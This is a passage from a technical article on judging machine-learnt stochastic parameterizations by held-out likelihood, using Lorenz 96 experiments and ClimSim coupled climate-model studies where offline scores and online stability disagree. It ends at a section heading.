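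The system is chaotic, and if one unit of model time represents five days, small errors double about as fast as errors in real weather forecasts do. The system also alternates between two persistent patterns, a more common one with two waves around the circle and a rarer one with a single wave. The real atmosphere similarly settles for a time into circulation patterns such as the North Atlantic Oscillation.

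Lorenz 96 is popular for testing parameterizations because researchers can run the full system with little compute and treat the result as the truth. They then assume that a forecaster has only enough compute to simulate the eight slow variables. The forecaster must replace the sum over the fast variables, called the sub-grid term, with something calculated from the slow ones.

No formula can do this exactly, because the same values of $X$ can occur with many arrangements of $Y$. The same problem arises with real weather. *Machine Learning for Stochastic Parametrisation* (Christensen, Kouhen and colleagues, 2024) compares a conventional formula with a simulation detailed enough to resolve individual storms. For each heating rate the formula predicts, the detailed simulation gives a range of rates, and the formula gives at best their average. A stochastic parameterization instead draws a random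 value from that range at each step. The draws must be correlated in time to have much effect on forecasts, because independent draws largely cancel out.

### Three replacements for the fast variables

All three models in the study move the slow variables forward by

$$X_{k,t+1}=X_{k,t}+\omega_k(X_t)-\Delta t\,\hat U_{k,t},$$

where $\omega_k$ is the change due to the known terms (transport, friction and forcing) and $\Delta t=0.005$, which corresponds to 36 minutes. They differ only in $\hat U$, the estimate of the sub-grid term.

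The first model, which Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2013, is a cubic polynomial plus noise:

$$\hat U_{k,t}=a_3X_{k,t}^3+a_2X_{k,t}^2+a_1X_{k,t}+a_0+h_{k,t+1},\qquad h_{k,t+1}=\varphi h_{k,t}+\sigma\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}\,z_{k,t+1}.$$

Each $z$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The noise $h$ keeps a fraction $\varphi$ of its previous value, so it changes gradually. Weather services use this kind of noise, called red noise, in many of their schemes.

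The second model is a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. It sets $\hat U_{k,t}=g(X_{k,t})+m_{k,t}+\sigma z_{k,t}$. One small network computes $g$ from the present state, and another predicts $m$ from the earlier random terms, using eight stored numbers for each location. The noise width $\sigma$ is a single number, learnt in training and then fixed. The third model is one of Gagne and colleagues' adversarially trained generators, a network that takes $X_{k,t}$ and red noise as inputs and returns $\hat U_{k,t}$.

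The recurrent network needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per step as the full system, the generator about a sixth, and the polynomial less than one two-hundredth. Parthipan and colleagues trained all three on runs of the full system with $F$ between 19 and 21, then tested them at $F=20$ and, to test generalisation, at $F=28$. In the validation run at $F=21.5$, $X$ ranges from −12 to 19 and the system spends 38 per cent of the time in the single-wave pattern. At $F=28$, $X$ ranges from −24 to 29 and the share rises to 50 per cent.

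### The likelihood of a sequence

The chain rule from the first section turns the likelihood of a whole sequence into a sum over steps. To evaluate one step, a researcher takes two successive true states and works out what the sub-grid term must have been:

$$U_{k,t}=\frac{X_{k,t}+\omega_k(X_t)-X_{k,t+1}}{\Delta t}.$$

If $X$ rises from 5.000 to 5.050 in one step and the known terms alone would have taken it to 5.060, the sub-grid term was 0.010/0.005, or 2. A model that predicted 1.95 for this step, before adding its last random draw, missed by 0.05. For the recurrent network, that miss has to come from the noise $\sigma z$, which has a normal density. Converting a density for $U$ into one for $X$ divides it by $\Delta t$, by the change-of-variables rule for units, and the log-likelihood of one variable at one step is therefore

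$$-\ln\sigma-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)-\frac{(U_{k,t}-g(X_{k,t})-m_{k,t})^2}{2\sigma^2}-\ln\Delta t.$$

The likelihood of the sequence is the sum of this over the eight variables and all steps. Training the network means choosing $g$, $m$ and $\sigma$ together to maximize the sum. The polynomial's likelihood has the same form, except that the noise $h_{k,t+1}$ has mean $\varphi h_{k,t}$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}$.

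The last term, $-\ln 0.005$, adds 5.30 nats whatever the model predicts. Halving the step would add another 0.69 nats through this term alone.

| | Polynomial | Recurrent network | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-likelihood, $F=20$ | 4.98 | 6.53 | about −100 million |
| Held-out log-likelihood, $F=28$ | 4.07 | 2.69 | about −500 million |
| Free simulation, $F=20$ | stable | stable | stable |
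| Free simulation, $F=28$ | runs to infinity | stable | stable |

Each test used 10,000 units of model time, equivalent to 137 years, or two million steps. The sum has 16 million terms, so the values of a few nats in the table can't be totals. Their size suggests that they are averages per variable and per step, although the published formula is for the sum. If they were averages per step for all eight variables together, the time step would contribute 42.4 nats, and a score of 4.98 would imply that the polynomial's noise had a width of about 26, more than the forcing $F$.

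If it is right, subtracting 5.30 from the scores at $F=20$ leaves −0.32 nats for the polynomial and 1.23 for the network. For normal errors, these correspond to one-step uncertainties in the sub-grid term of about 0.33 and 0.07, so the network can predict the next value nearly five times as precisely as the polynomial. That ratio is a more informative comparison than either score.

### Agreement at the familiar forcing

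At $F=20$, the network is the best of the three models by likelihood, and mostly by the other measures too. Parthipan and colleagues ran ensembles of 40 forecasts from each of 745 starting states, for the equivalent of 17.5 days. The network and the polynomial had the smallest errors. In a reliable ensemble, the spread of the members should equal the error of their mean. The network came closer to this than the polynomial, clearly for the first five days and slightly afterwards. The generator had the largest errors and too small a spread.

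They then ran each model freely for the equivalent of 685 years and compared its statistics with those of the full system. The table gives the KL divergence between the histograms, where lower is better.

| Distribution, $F=20$ | Polynomial | Recurrent network | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of $X$ | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Strength of the two-wave pattern | 0.59 | 0.45 | 7.70 |
| Strength of the single-wave pattern | 0.54 | 0.05 | 8.36 |
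| Both strengths jointly | 64 | 32 | 735 |

These numbers can rank the models, but they aren't in nats. With about 10 million time steps in each simulation, the logarithm of the ratio between two occupied bins can't exceed about 16, so a KL divergence calculated from those bins can't either. The sums probably use densities without multiplying by the bin width. The ranking looks solid. When a referee objected that the number of bins was arbitrary, Parthipan and colleagues repeated two of the comparisons with a range of bin counts, and the network had the lowest divergence every time.

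The network was also the only model that reproduced both wave patterns with any success, although the rarer one still appeared too seldom. Its advantage came mainly from its memory, since replacing $g$ with the polynomial's cubic hardly changed its performance at this forcing, and its residual errors were correlated over much shorter times than the polynomial's. This supports the argument that the sequence likelihood accounts for correlations in time without a statistic designed to measure them.

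### Why the polynomial scores well and then explodes

At $F=28$, the polynomial's log-likelihood is 1.38 nats higher than the network's, so it gives each observed value about four times the density, but it can't produce a simulation at all.

Parthipan and colleagues attribute the explosions to the cubic, which is badly wrong when $X$ is well outside the training range, above about 19. A polynomial's highest power dominates at large values. If $a_3$ is negative, subtracting $\hat U$ pushes a large positive $X$ further up, which makes the next push stronger. With $a_3=-0.002$, for example, the cubic term adds 6.75 per unit of time at $X=15$, while friction removes 15. At $X=60$, the cubic term adds 432 and friction removes only 60. From there, the cubic term alone would take $X$ to infinity in 0.07 units of time, or about eight hours.

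The full system never reaches 60, so no test on its record can include a forecast that starts there. The record at $F=28$ goes somewhat beyond the training range, up to 29, and the polynomial's likelihood drops by 0.91 nats. But each one-step forecast starts from a true state, so an overshoot in one doesn't affect the next.

The noise term further hides the cubic's errors. To score the polynomial, a researcher calculates $h$ as whatever the cubic leaves unexplained. Suppose the cubic is 3 units too low for a run of steps, and $\varphi$ is 0.99. Then $h$ will be close to 3 throughout, and the forecast for its next value will be 2.97. The error of 0.03 is about a tenth of the one-step noise width inferred above, and lowers the log-likelihood by less than 0.01 nats. In a free simulation, $h$ comes from random draws unrelated to the cubic's error, so it does not make up the missing 3 units.

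The likelihood penalizes a model for exploding, but the penalty can be tiny. By the chain rule, the sum of the one-step scores along the true record is also the log-density that the freely running model gives to the whole record. A model's probabilities for all possible runs add up to 1, so any probability given to exploding runs leaves less for finite runs, and every true run is finite. If half of a model's runs explode within each unit of time, the smallest possible loss is $\ln 2=0.69$ nats per unit of time. One unit of time contains 200 steps of eight variables, so the loss per value can be as small as 0.0004 nats, which would not show in a table with two decimal places. At that rate of explosion, only about one simulation in 260,000 would survive for three months.

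### A model that produces noise 99 per cent of the time

Machine-learning researchers knew of such cases well before the Lorenz 96 study. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, discuss models that generate images and repeat an argument that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Let $p$ be an excellent model and $q$ a useless one that produces white noise. Build a third model that first picks one of the two at random, with a 1 per cent chance of $p$, and then generates a complete image from it. Its density is $0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)$, and

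$$\ln\left[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\right]\ge\ln p(x)-\ln 100.$$

So 99 per cent of this model's images are noise, but its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats per image below that of the excellent model. The gaps between published models can be thousands of nats, even for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

The loss is 4.61 nats per sample, so its effect on the score depends heavily on what counts as a sample. Suppose the Lorenz 96 network were mixed with noise in this way. If the choice between the network and noise were made once for the whole test record, the loss would be spread over 16 million values, and the score at $F=20$ would still be 6.53. If the choice were made separately for every variable at every step, the loss could be almost 4.61 nats per value, and the score could fall as low as 1.92.

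A model can also produce realistic samples but have poor likelihood. Theis and colleagues describe a model that stores its training images and reproduces them with imperceptible noise. Its images look perfect, but it assigns very little density to new ones. A weather model that replayed past years would have the same fault. Theis and colleagues also describe a mixture that draws 99 per cent of its images from the stored set and the rest from a good model. Its output looks realistic, and its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats below the good model's. They conclude that likelihood and the appearance of samples are largely independent when the data have many dimensions.

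This doesn't make the noise mixture useless, as Theis and colleagues go on to explain. If part of an image is known and the task is to fill in the rest, the known part shows almost at once which of the two models is at work. The weight on the good model becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+99\,q(x)/p(x)},$$

where $x$ is now the known part. A forecaster who uses such a mixture is in the same position. If the good model leads the noise by 1 nat per value, 20 past observations raise its weight from 1 per cent to more than 99.9999 per cent, and the forecast for the next step is practically the good model's forecast. A climate simulation that starts from nothing is noise 99 times out of 100. High likelihood is therefore much better evidence about forecasts that start from recent observations than about long free runs. The polynomial is a less artificial example of the same thing, although its forecasts fail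 because errors feed on themselves and not because of a hidden choice at the start.

*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) repeats the mixture argument and proposes judging generated samples one at a time to show what proportion are bad. For Lorenz 96, that would mean counting the runs that exploded.

### A few bad stretches sink the network

The network's likelihood fell by 3.84 nats between the two forcings, far more than the polynomial's, yet its free simulations at $F=28$ were stable and realistic. Its distribution of $X$ diverged from the true one by 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the generator. The network also had the lower divergence for the two wave patterns, although both models produced too few very strong waves. In ensemble forecasts at forcings of 28, 32, 35 and 40, the network generally had smaller errors than the generator and a spread closer to the size of its errors.

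Parthipan and colleagues traced the low score to a tiny number of stretches where the network's predictions were extremely poor. The network uses the same noise width $\sigma$ at every step. This width suits most of the record but is much too narrow where the sub-grid term is hard to predict, which makes the squared term in the log-likelihood very large. An error of 50 widths lowers that step's log-likelihood by 1,250 nats. If this happens once in 1,000 steps and the other 999 predictions are perfect, the average still falls by 1.25 nats. One such error in about every 325 steps would account for the entire drop.

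A large miss lowers the polynomial's log-likelihood less because its forecasts are wider. With the widths inferred above, a miss of 50 network widths is about 3.5 units of the sub-grid term, or 10.6 polynomial widths, and lowers the polynomial's log-likelihood at that step by 56 nats. If this happens once in 1,000 steps, the polynomial's average falls by 0.06 nats. A few large misses can therefore give a precise model with a fixed width a lower average than a vaguer model, even if the precise model is better on nearly all the other steps.

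These stretches are easy to find because the log-likelihood is a sum. A researcher can sort its terms and look at what the system was doing when the worst ones occurred. The code published with the paper, *raghul-parthipan/l96_rnn*, includes an example of such a diagnosis. To fix the problem, Parthipan and colleagues suggest letting another network set $\sigma$ according to the circumstances. If that network increased $\sigma$ fiftyfold at the right moment, the miss that lowered the log-likelihood by 1,250 nats would lower it by 4.4.

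The network did well on all the usual statistics, so they did not reveal the problem. An unexpectedly low likelihood led to a specific fault and a remedy for it, which is the study's best evidence that likelihood is useful for diagnosis. The same result is weaker evidence that likelihood is useful for ranking models, because the fault was confined to a few moments and did not spoil the simulations.

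### The generator's score

A log-likelihood of −100 million mostly reflects how it was calculated rather than how bad the model is. As explained in the first section, it was calculated for a copy of the generator with added normal noise of standard deviation 0.001. With so little noise, an error of 0.01 in the sub-grid term lowers the log-likelihood by 50 nats, and an error of 1 lowers it by 500,000. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, an error of 1 would lower it by only 50.

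The value also changed greatly between versions of the paper. In the 2022 preprint, Parthipan and colleagues reported about −38 nats for the generator at $F=20$ and −147 at $F=28$, with the same added noise. They had trained the generator only at $F=20$, as Gagne and colleagues did, and a referee called the comparison with the network unfair. According to their *Author response*, they then retrained the generator and the polynomial on the same data as the network. The polynomial's two likelihoods changed by at most 0.02 nats, while the generator's fell to hundreds of millions of nats below zero.

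If the generator's values are also averages per variable and step, the preprint figures correspond to typical errors of 0.010 and 0.018, and the later figures to errors of 14 and 32. Errors that large are hard to reconcile with stable simulations whose distribution of $X$ was fairly close to the truth at $F=28$, so the likelihood estimate may be wrong. The likelihood of the altered generator is an average over all possible histories of its hidden noise, which Parthipan and colleagues approximated with 50 histories drawn from a separately trained network. If none of the 50 fits the record closely, the estimate is far too low. They repeated the calculation 50 times and got nearly the same value each time, but a sampler that consistently misses the right histories would also give consistent results. They acknowledge that the true value could be higher.

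The retrained generator's ensembles were overconfident, and in the long simulation at $F=20$ it produced only the more common of the two wave patterns. These are better reasons to distrust it. Parthipan and colleagues suspect mode collapse, a frequent failure of adversarial training in which the generator stops producing some kinds of output. A small experiment by Theis and colleagues shows why the training method matters here. They fitted a single normal distribution to data in separate clusters. Maximum likelihood gave a wide distribution that covered all the clusters and the empty space between them. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which adversarial training approximates under ideal conditions, gave a narrow distribution that fitted one cluster well and missed the rest.

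Some of Gagne and colleagues' generators had outperformed the polynomial, and the models with the most skilful forecasts generally also had the most realistic climates. Parthipan and colleagues could not reproduce these results with the same set-up, which they blame on the instability of adversarial training. Christensen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Lorenz 96 study, add that nobody knows whether such a generator learns the distribution it is meant to imitate.

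### A complement to other measures

Parthipan and colleagues propose using held-out likelihood alongside the existing measures. They expect free simulations to improve as likelihood improves, but say this is not guaranteed. This caution is partly a response to peer review. In *Review of "Using Probabilistic Machine Learning to Better Model Temporal Patterns"*, Perezhogin (2023) had asked them to state that likelihood is an offline metric.

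The proposal has not become standard practice even for Lorenz 96. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) trained several normalising flows by maximum likelihood on the same system at $F=20$. It compared the flows with polynomials by the error and spread of ensemble forecasts and by long-run statistics, but its main results do not include held-out likelihood. The table gives the Hellinger distance between each model's long-run distribution of $X$ and the true one, which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

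| Model | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|
| Cubic polynomial with red noise | 0.031 |
| Cubic polynomial without noise | 0.042 |
| Flow trained with red noise built in | 0.052 |
| Flow given the present state | 0.057 |
| Flow given the present and previous states | 0.072 |

All the flows did worse on this measure than even the polynomial without noise. Kühbacher and colleagues suggest that small errors in the flows' one-step distributions build up during a long run, and that simple polynomials have an advantage because the distribution of $X$ is close to normal. All the distances are small, however, and with red noise as their random input, the flows had slightly lower forecast errors than the polynomial with red noise. From the equivalent of 10 days onwards, the polynomial's spread matched its errors marginally better than the flows' did.

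Without held-out likelihoods for all the models, we can't tell whether the flows had the better likelihood and the worse climate or were worse on both, so this result doesn't necessarily show a failure of likelihood. Most of the flows learnt the distribution of the sub-grid term at one moment, given the state, and Kühbacher and colleagues added the correlation in time afterwards. The sequence likelihood would have included that correlation during training. The flow with built-in red noise, which they trained on sequences, came closest to the true distribution among the flows but still did worse than the polynomials.

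Another response is to train the model on trajectories instead of single steps. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) does this for ensemble forecasts of Lorenz 96, using the CRPS as the score. A score over several steps includes errors that build up from step to step, which a one-step score can't measure.

Perezhogin also asked whether the likelihood of a trajectory can still be computed in a full climate model. It can be computed for Lorenz 96 because the sub-grid term can be recovered exactly from two successive states. This may be impossible in a climate model with many interacting components, and researchers usually maximise the likelihood of the sub-grid terms instead. The two procedures are equivalent for Lorenz 96 but may not be for other models. Parthipan and colleagues suggest that this could be one reason why machine-learnt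 components that do well in offline tests often make the coupled model blow up.

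## Machine-learnt components in climate models: test scores and coupled runs

In the Lorenz 96 model, the parameterization with the best likelihood failed when it ran outside its training conditions. A global climate model has far more variables and runs for decades, so held-out scores could be an even worse guide to simulation quality there. Researchers have coupled thousands of machine-learnt components to climate models, but they usually report squared error instead of likelihood.

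### Squared error as a likelihood

Suppose a component predicts a single value for the heating of a grid cell. To turn this into a probabilistic forecast, centre a normal distribution on the prediction and give it the same spread $\sigma$ everywhere. If MSE is the mean squared error on the held-out data, the average log-likelihood is

$$-\ln\sigma-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{2\sigma^2}.$$

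Only the last term differs between models, so likelihood ranks them in the same order as squared error, as Jewson showed for normal forecasts with equal spreads. If each model instead gets a constant spread equal to its own RMSE, the average log-likelihood becomes $-\ln\mathrm{RMSE}-1.42$. The order is still the same, and a 1 per cent reduction in RMSE raises the average by about 0.01 nats.

Climate researchers often report $R^2=1-\mathrm{MSE}/V$, the share of an output's variance $V$ that the model explains. If the forecasts for $K$ outputs are independent normal distributions with standard deviations $\sqrt{V_k}$, their joint log-likelihood is a constant minus $\tfrac K2(1-\overline{R^2})$, where $\overline{R^2}$ is the average over the outputs. Ranking models by average $R^2$ is therefore the same as ranking them by a normal likelihood with fixed variances. Mean absolute error likewise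 corresponds to a Laplace distribution of fixed width.

These equivalences do not hold for models that learn how their predictive uncertainty varies between situations or how their errors are correlated. The large coupled studies described below report only $R^2$ and RMSE, so they give direct evidence about fixed-variance likelihood but only indirect evidence about likelihoods that include learned uncertainty or error correlations.

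### How small errors build up

A coupled run tests a component online, inside a climate model, so the component's errors feed back into its later inputs. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *ClimSim-Online* that small errors can accumulate over the 26,280 steps of a simulated year.

Squared error gives little weight to the errors that accumulate fastest. Suppose the temperature error at each step has a constant bias of 0.001 K and a random part, independent from step to step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 K. The bias makes up 1 per cent of the squared error, and removing it would improve the log-likelihood by only 0.005 nats per value. If nothing counteracted these errors, the random part would add up to about 1.6 K over a year and the bias to 26 K. In a climate model, a warmer atmosphere loses more heat to space, which limits the drift, but the simulated climate still settles at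 the wrong temperature.

As the state drifts, the component may also receive inputs unlike any in its training data. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) gives this as the typical reason components with high offline skill perform poorly in a running model. The component's predictions then get worse, which makes the state drift further, as happened with the cubic polynomial in Lorenz 96. Some designs limit these errors. Yuval and O'Gorman (2020), in *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid processes for climate modeling*, obtained stable simulations with a random forest, which averages outputs from the training data and so cannot predict a value outside their range.

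### The ClimSim dataset

ClimSim is a public dataset for training such components. It comes from E3SM-MMF, a climate model that runs a small cloud simulation inside every column of its global grid. Each cloud simulation takes ten-second steps on a strip of 64 narrower columns, 2 km apart, and requires a lot of computation. The task is to replace the cloud simulation with a neural network that predicts its average effect on the global grid column over 20 minutes.

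In the basic version, the network receives 124 numbers: temperature and humidity at 60 heights, surface pressure, sunlight and two heat fluxes from the surface. It returns 128: the heating and moistening at each height, plus rain, snow and six radiation fluxes. A fuller version, with 617 inputs and 368 outputs, includes winds and clouds. The low-resolution dataset covers the globe with 384 columns and has 100 million samples from ten simulated years. The last two years are for testing, and a one-month gap separates them from the earlier data.

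Yu and colleagues trained six baseline models, two of them with likelihood-based objectives. The first is a regression network, fitted by maximum likelihood, that predicts a mean and a spread for each output. A flexible network can raise the training likelihood without limit by matching training values exactly and shrinking the spread towards zero, so they penalized large weights and fitted only the mean for the first third of training. The second is a variational autoencoder, trained by maximizing a lower bound on the log-likelihood. They chose the settings of both models by CRPS and did not report held-out likelihood.

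The table gives the test errors for heating, in watts per square metre. For the three models that make single-valued predictions, CRPS equals mean absolute error.

| Baseline | RMSE | Mean absolute error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 4.369 | 2.585 | 2.585 |
| Plain network | 4.421 | 2.683 | 2.683 |
| Ensemble of 128 plain networks | 4.482 | 2.685 | 2.305 |
| Encoder-decoder | 4.696 | 2.864 | 2.864 |
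| Variational autoencoder | 4.721 | 2.732 | 2.708 |
| Regression fitted by likelihood | 4.825 | 2.845 | 2.158 |

The regression fitted by likelihood has the worst RMSE but the best CRPS, and the same is true for moistening. The variational autoencoder's spread barely improves its score.

Yu and colleagues used other networks for the coupled runs. Three plain networks all crashed the climate model within two simulated months. Six U-Nets, which are convolutional networks that process the column at several vertical resolutions, all completed the year. The U-Nets also had better offline $R^2$ at all heights and for all variables, so the offline score agreed with the coupled results. However, the U-Nets had the extra advantage of receiving information from previous time steps.

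After a few months, three of the U-Nets had growing errors and clouds unlike any in the training data. The other three used constraints from *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2024). These networks predict only the total amount of cloud, and a fixed rule divides it into liquid and ice by temperature, which prevents liquid clouds in air below −20 °C. The model also deletes any cloud in the stratosphere. With these constraints, the global temperature error levelled off at about 2 K and the humidity error stayed below 1 gram per kilogram.

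These errors measure differences from E3SM-MMF, which has faults of its own. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) notes that the high-resolution ClimSim simulation produces more rain than observed, and a perfect copy would reproduce the excess.

### From a competition to coupled runs

In 2024 the competition website Kaggle hosted a three-month contest on ClimSim with 50,000 dollars in prizes. About 700 teams submitted more than 10,000 sets of predictions, which Kaggle ranked by average $R^2$. Hundreds of teams beat a U-Net baseline. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) then tested in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* whether the winning ideas also improved coupled simulations.

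Lin and colleagues took one network design from each of the top five teams, plus the U-Net, and trained them under the same conditions. They trained each design in five set-ups with three random seeds each, for a total of 90 networks. Most of the winners' lead over the U-Net disappeared. The winning entries had typically averaged several different networks. Competitors had also shared the trick of assuming that all liquid cloud in the stratosphere, which is hard to predict, would vanish within one time step. Lin and colleagues suggest that the U-Net's poor predictions of this cloud may account for much of its original deficit.

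The first-place design, the Squeezeformer, still had the best $R^2$ for every variable, and the third-place design had the worst. The table compares these scores with the coupled runs, which covered five simulated years with standard inputs and four with expanded inputs. The expanded inputs add the component's earlier outputs, the large-scale changes in temperature, moisture and wind, and the latitude.

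| Design (place in competition) | Offline $R^2$ | Coupled, standard inputs | Coupled, expanded inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezeformer (1st) | Best | Stable | Crashed within ten days |
| Pure ResLSTM (2nd) | Middle | Stable | Temperature error varied more between seeds |
| Pao Model (3rd) | Worst | Stable | One run of three finished |
| ConvNeXt (4th) | Middle | Large temperature errors | Lowest temperature error |
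| Encoder-Decoder LSTM (5th) | Middle | Stable | Temperature error varied more between seeds |
| U-Net (baseline) | Middle | Stable | Stable |

With standard inputs, the designs with the best and worst offline scores both ran stably, but one from the middle of the ranking did not. The expanded inputs raised $R^2$ for all six designs, but in the coupled runs they made the Squeezeformer unstable while making ConvNeXt stable. Lin and colleagues ask whether networks like the Squeezeformer, which can directly relate any two heights in a column, learn links between distant heights that do not hold in the running model.

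Networks that differed only in their random seed had almost the same offline $R^2$, so the score could not predict which of them would crash. In two of the set-ups, one of three such networks crashed in the fourth or fifth year while the other two kept running.

All the designs had similar patterns of error in temperature and humidity. Nearly all the coupled runs were too warm high above the poles, and all the designs produced too little water vapour in the tropics. Offline, the designs predicted too much moistening near the surface in the tropics and too little higher up, and these errors grew with rainfall intensity. Lin and colleagues suspect that such offline biases cause some of the coupled ones, and say the similarity may reflect a limitation of judging entries by $R^2$. As in the earlier example, a small bias adds little to the squared error, so competitors had little reason to remove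 it.

The competition's best run for temperature had an error 11 per cent lower than the previous best from the U-Net group. For humidity, only one of the 90 networks, a U-Net, beat the earlier record. No network improved on the earlier results for every variable.

### Thousands of coupled networks

Three seeds per set-up are too few to detect small differences. In *Navigating the Noise*, an earlier study led by the same researcher, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 2,970 networks, 330 for each of nine designs, and coupled every one to a simpler climate model of an ocean-covered planet. Within each design, the networks had randomly chosen sizes and training settings. Each run was meant to last one simulated year. The table gives the share of runs that lasted the full year, the median temperature error of those runs, and the average offline error in heating.

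| Design | Runs that finished | Coupled error (K) | Offline error (K per day) | Rank correlation of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43% | 3.48 | 1.93 | 0.86 |
| Trained on absolute error | 75% | 4.64 | 1.91 | 0.71 |
| No dropout | 28% | 2.51 | 1.85 | 0.35 |
| No memory of the previous step | 10% | 4.28 | 2.50 | 0.31 |
| Trained on three climates | 70% | 3.24 | 1.93 | 0.86 |

Lin and colleagues found that two changes that lowered offline error had opposite effects in coupled runs. Training on absolute error made crashes much rarer but the surviving simulations less accurate. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made the simulations more accurate but crashes more common. Removing memory fit the researchers' expectation that offline error, coupled error and stability would improve together, since it worsened all three.

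The switch to absolute error amounts to changing from a normal to a Laplace likelihood. Lin and colleagues tried it because heating and moistening rates looked closer to a Laplace distribution. It reduced the offline RMSE by 1.2 per cent, equivalent to a gain of about 0.012 nats per value, but raised the coupled temperature error by a third. They do not know why, but one possible reason is that predicting the median minimises absolute error, and the median can differ from the mean when heating is skewed. If identical inputs lead to 10 K per day of heating one time in ten and none otherwise, the mean is 1 K per day but the median is zero, so a component that always predicts the median would leave out all of that heating.

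Adding two climates to the training data, one with a sea surface 4 K colder and one with a sea surface 4 K warmer, had no detectable effect on the usual offline error but made the coupled runs more stable and accurate. The extra climates probably helped because a drifting simulation was then less likely to reach states the network had never seen.

The correlation of 0.86 is the strongest evidence in favour of offline scores. Among standard networks that did not crash, those with lower offline error generally gave better simulations. Much of this correlation may be due to dropout, which varied between networks and strongly affected both offline error and simulation error. Without dropout, the correlation fell to 0.35 for temperature, and there was no detectable relationship for humidity.

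Researchers can use offline scores to reject poor components with little computation. Training all 2,970 networks took about 2,290 hours on a graphics processor, or 46 minutes each, and nobody could have coupled all 10,000 Kaggle submissions to a climate model. The design without memory had the worst offline error and the lowest survival rate, so an offline test would have ruled it out. *Evaluating the prediction of subgrid eddy kinetic energy* (2026) uses offline tests in this way as a first step towards adding a learnt component for ocean eddies to the UK's Earth System Model.

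Choosing among the remaining candidates takes many coupled runs. Lin and colleagues estimate that it would take 29 networks per design to detect the benefit of removing dropout, and 312 to detect the benefit of extra climates. The network with the smallest temperature biases, out of all 2,970, came from a design that did worse offline than the standard one and crashed more often. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran the ICON climate model stably for ten simulated years with a learnt cloud component. They credit physical constraints and repeated tests in the coupled model, and report that strong offline performance was not enough on its own.

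### Better offline tests

Testing components on conditions unlike the training data has had mixed results as a way to predict their performance. In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin and colleagues measured offline error over several climates, but for most designs this predicted the coupled error less well than the ordinary measure did. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) looked at performance under climate change instead, and found that tests on unfamiliar seasons are a useful guide to it, provided that the change is large enough.

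Other researchers have added physics to the offline criterion. In turbulence, energy moves between large and small eddies, and a component can predict the average forces well but get this transfer wrong. *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure* (2025) describes a formula with this fault, which gave accurate forces but unstable simulations. A search that also required the right energy transfer found a formula that stayed stable, as long as the grid was fine enough to capture most of the swirling motion.

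Changing the training data and inputs can also make offline scores a better indication of how a network will perform in simulations. Wu and Lele (2025), in *Addressing A Posteriori Performance Degradation in Neural Network Subgrid Stress Models*, achieved this for turbulence networks by training them on data smoothed in two ways and removing the more complicated inputs.

For components with a random part, squared error is a poor guide even when it is measured in the running model. *Structure-preserving stochastic parameterization of a barotropic coupled ocean-atmosphere model with Ornstein--Uhlenbeck noise* (2026) compares ensembles with and without random forcing in a simple model of ocean and atmosphere. The ensemble without it had the lower RMSE but generally the worse CRPS, because its members gradually became too similar. *Score-Based Stochastic Closure Modeling via Offline Indirect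 Learning and Online Data Assimilation* (2026), which tests two random components for turbulence, gives offline scores more support. The component with the larger offline errors also had the larger errors in simulations, which used 512 ensemble members from each of four held-out starting states. With only two components, the rankings could easily have agreed by chance.

### Training through the running model

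Instead of looking for a better offline score, researchers can train the component inside the simulation. Let $s_t$ be the state of the model, $f$ the component with parameters $\theta$, and $S$ the solver that advances the state by one step, so that $s_{t+1}=S(s_t,f(s_t;\theta))$. A change in the parameters then affects the next state in two ways:

$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta}=\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial s}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial f}\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\right)\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial f}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}.$$

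The last term is the direct effect of $\theta$ on the component's present output. The term before it is the effect of $\theta$ through all the component's earlier outputs, which have already changed the state. In offline training, $s_t$ is a recorded state that does not depend on $\theta$, so only the last term remains.

A machine-learnt component sometimes works in a simulation only if its training includes the effect of its earlier outputs. In *Online learning of subgrid-scale models for quasi-geostrophic turbulence in planetary interiors* (2025), components trained offline always led to unstable simulations, so the researchers trained through the solver instead.

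The best-known example for the whole atmosphere is NeuralGCM, from *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023). Its solver is differentiable, so a computer can calculate the derivatives in the formula above automatically. NeuralGCM's forecasts for 1 to 10 days were competitive with those of other machine-learning models. With prescribed sea temperatures, it also tracked quantities such as global mean temperature over several decades.

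This training does not guarantee stability, because a training run of a few days can't reveal an error that takes months to appear. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) presents a version that remained stable for decades and simulated rainfall better than traditional climate models. The researchers chose it as the most stable of several versions trained with different random seeds.

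Most climate models are written in Fortran and are not differentiable, and rewriting them would take enormous effort. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* describes an alternative that uses data assimilation, which forecasters use to correct a running model with observations. Researchers first train a component offline and let it correct the running model, then use observations to make any further correction needed. The sum of the two corrections becomes the target for another round of offline training, which now includes states that the component helped create.

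## Global AI weather ensembles, which are judged without likelihood

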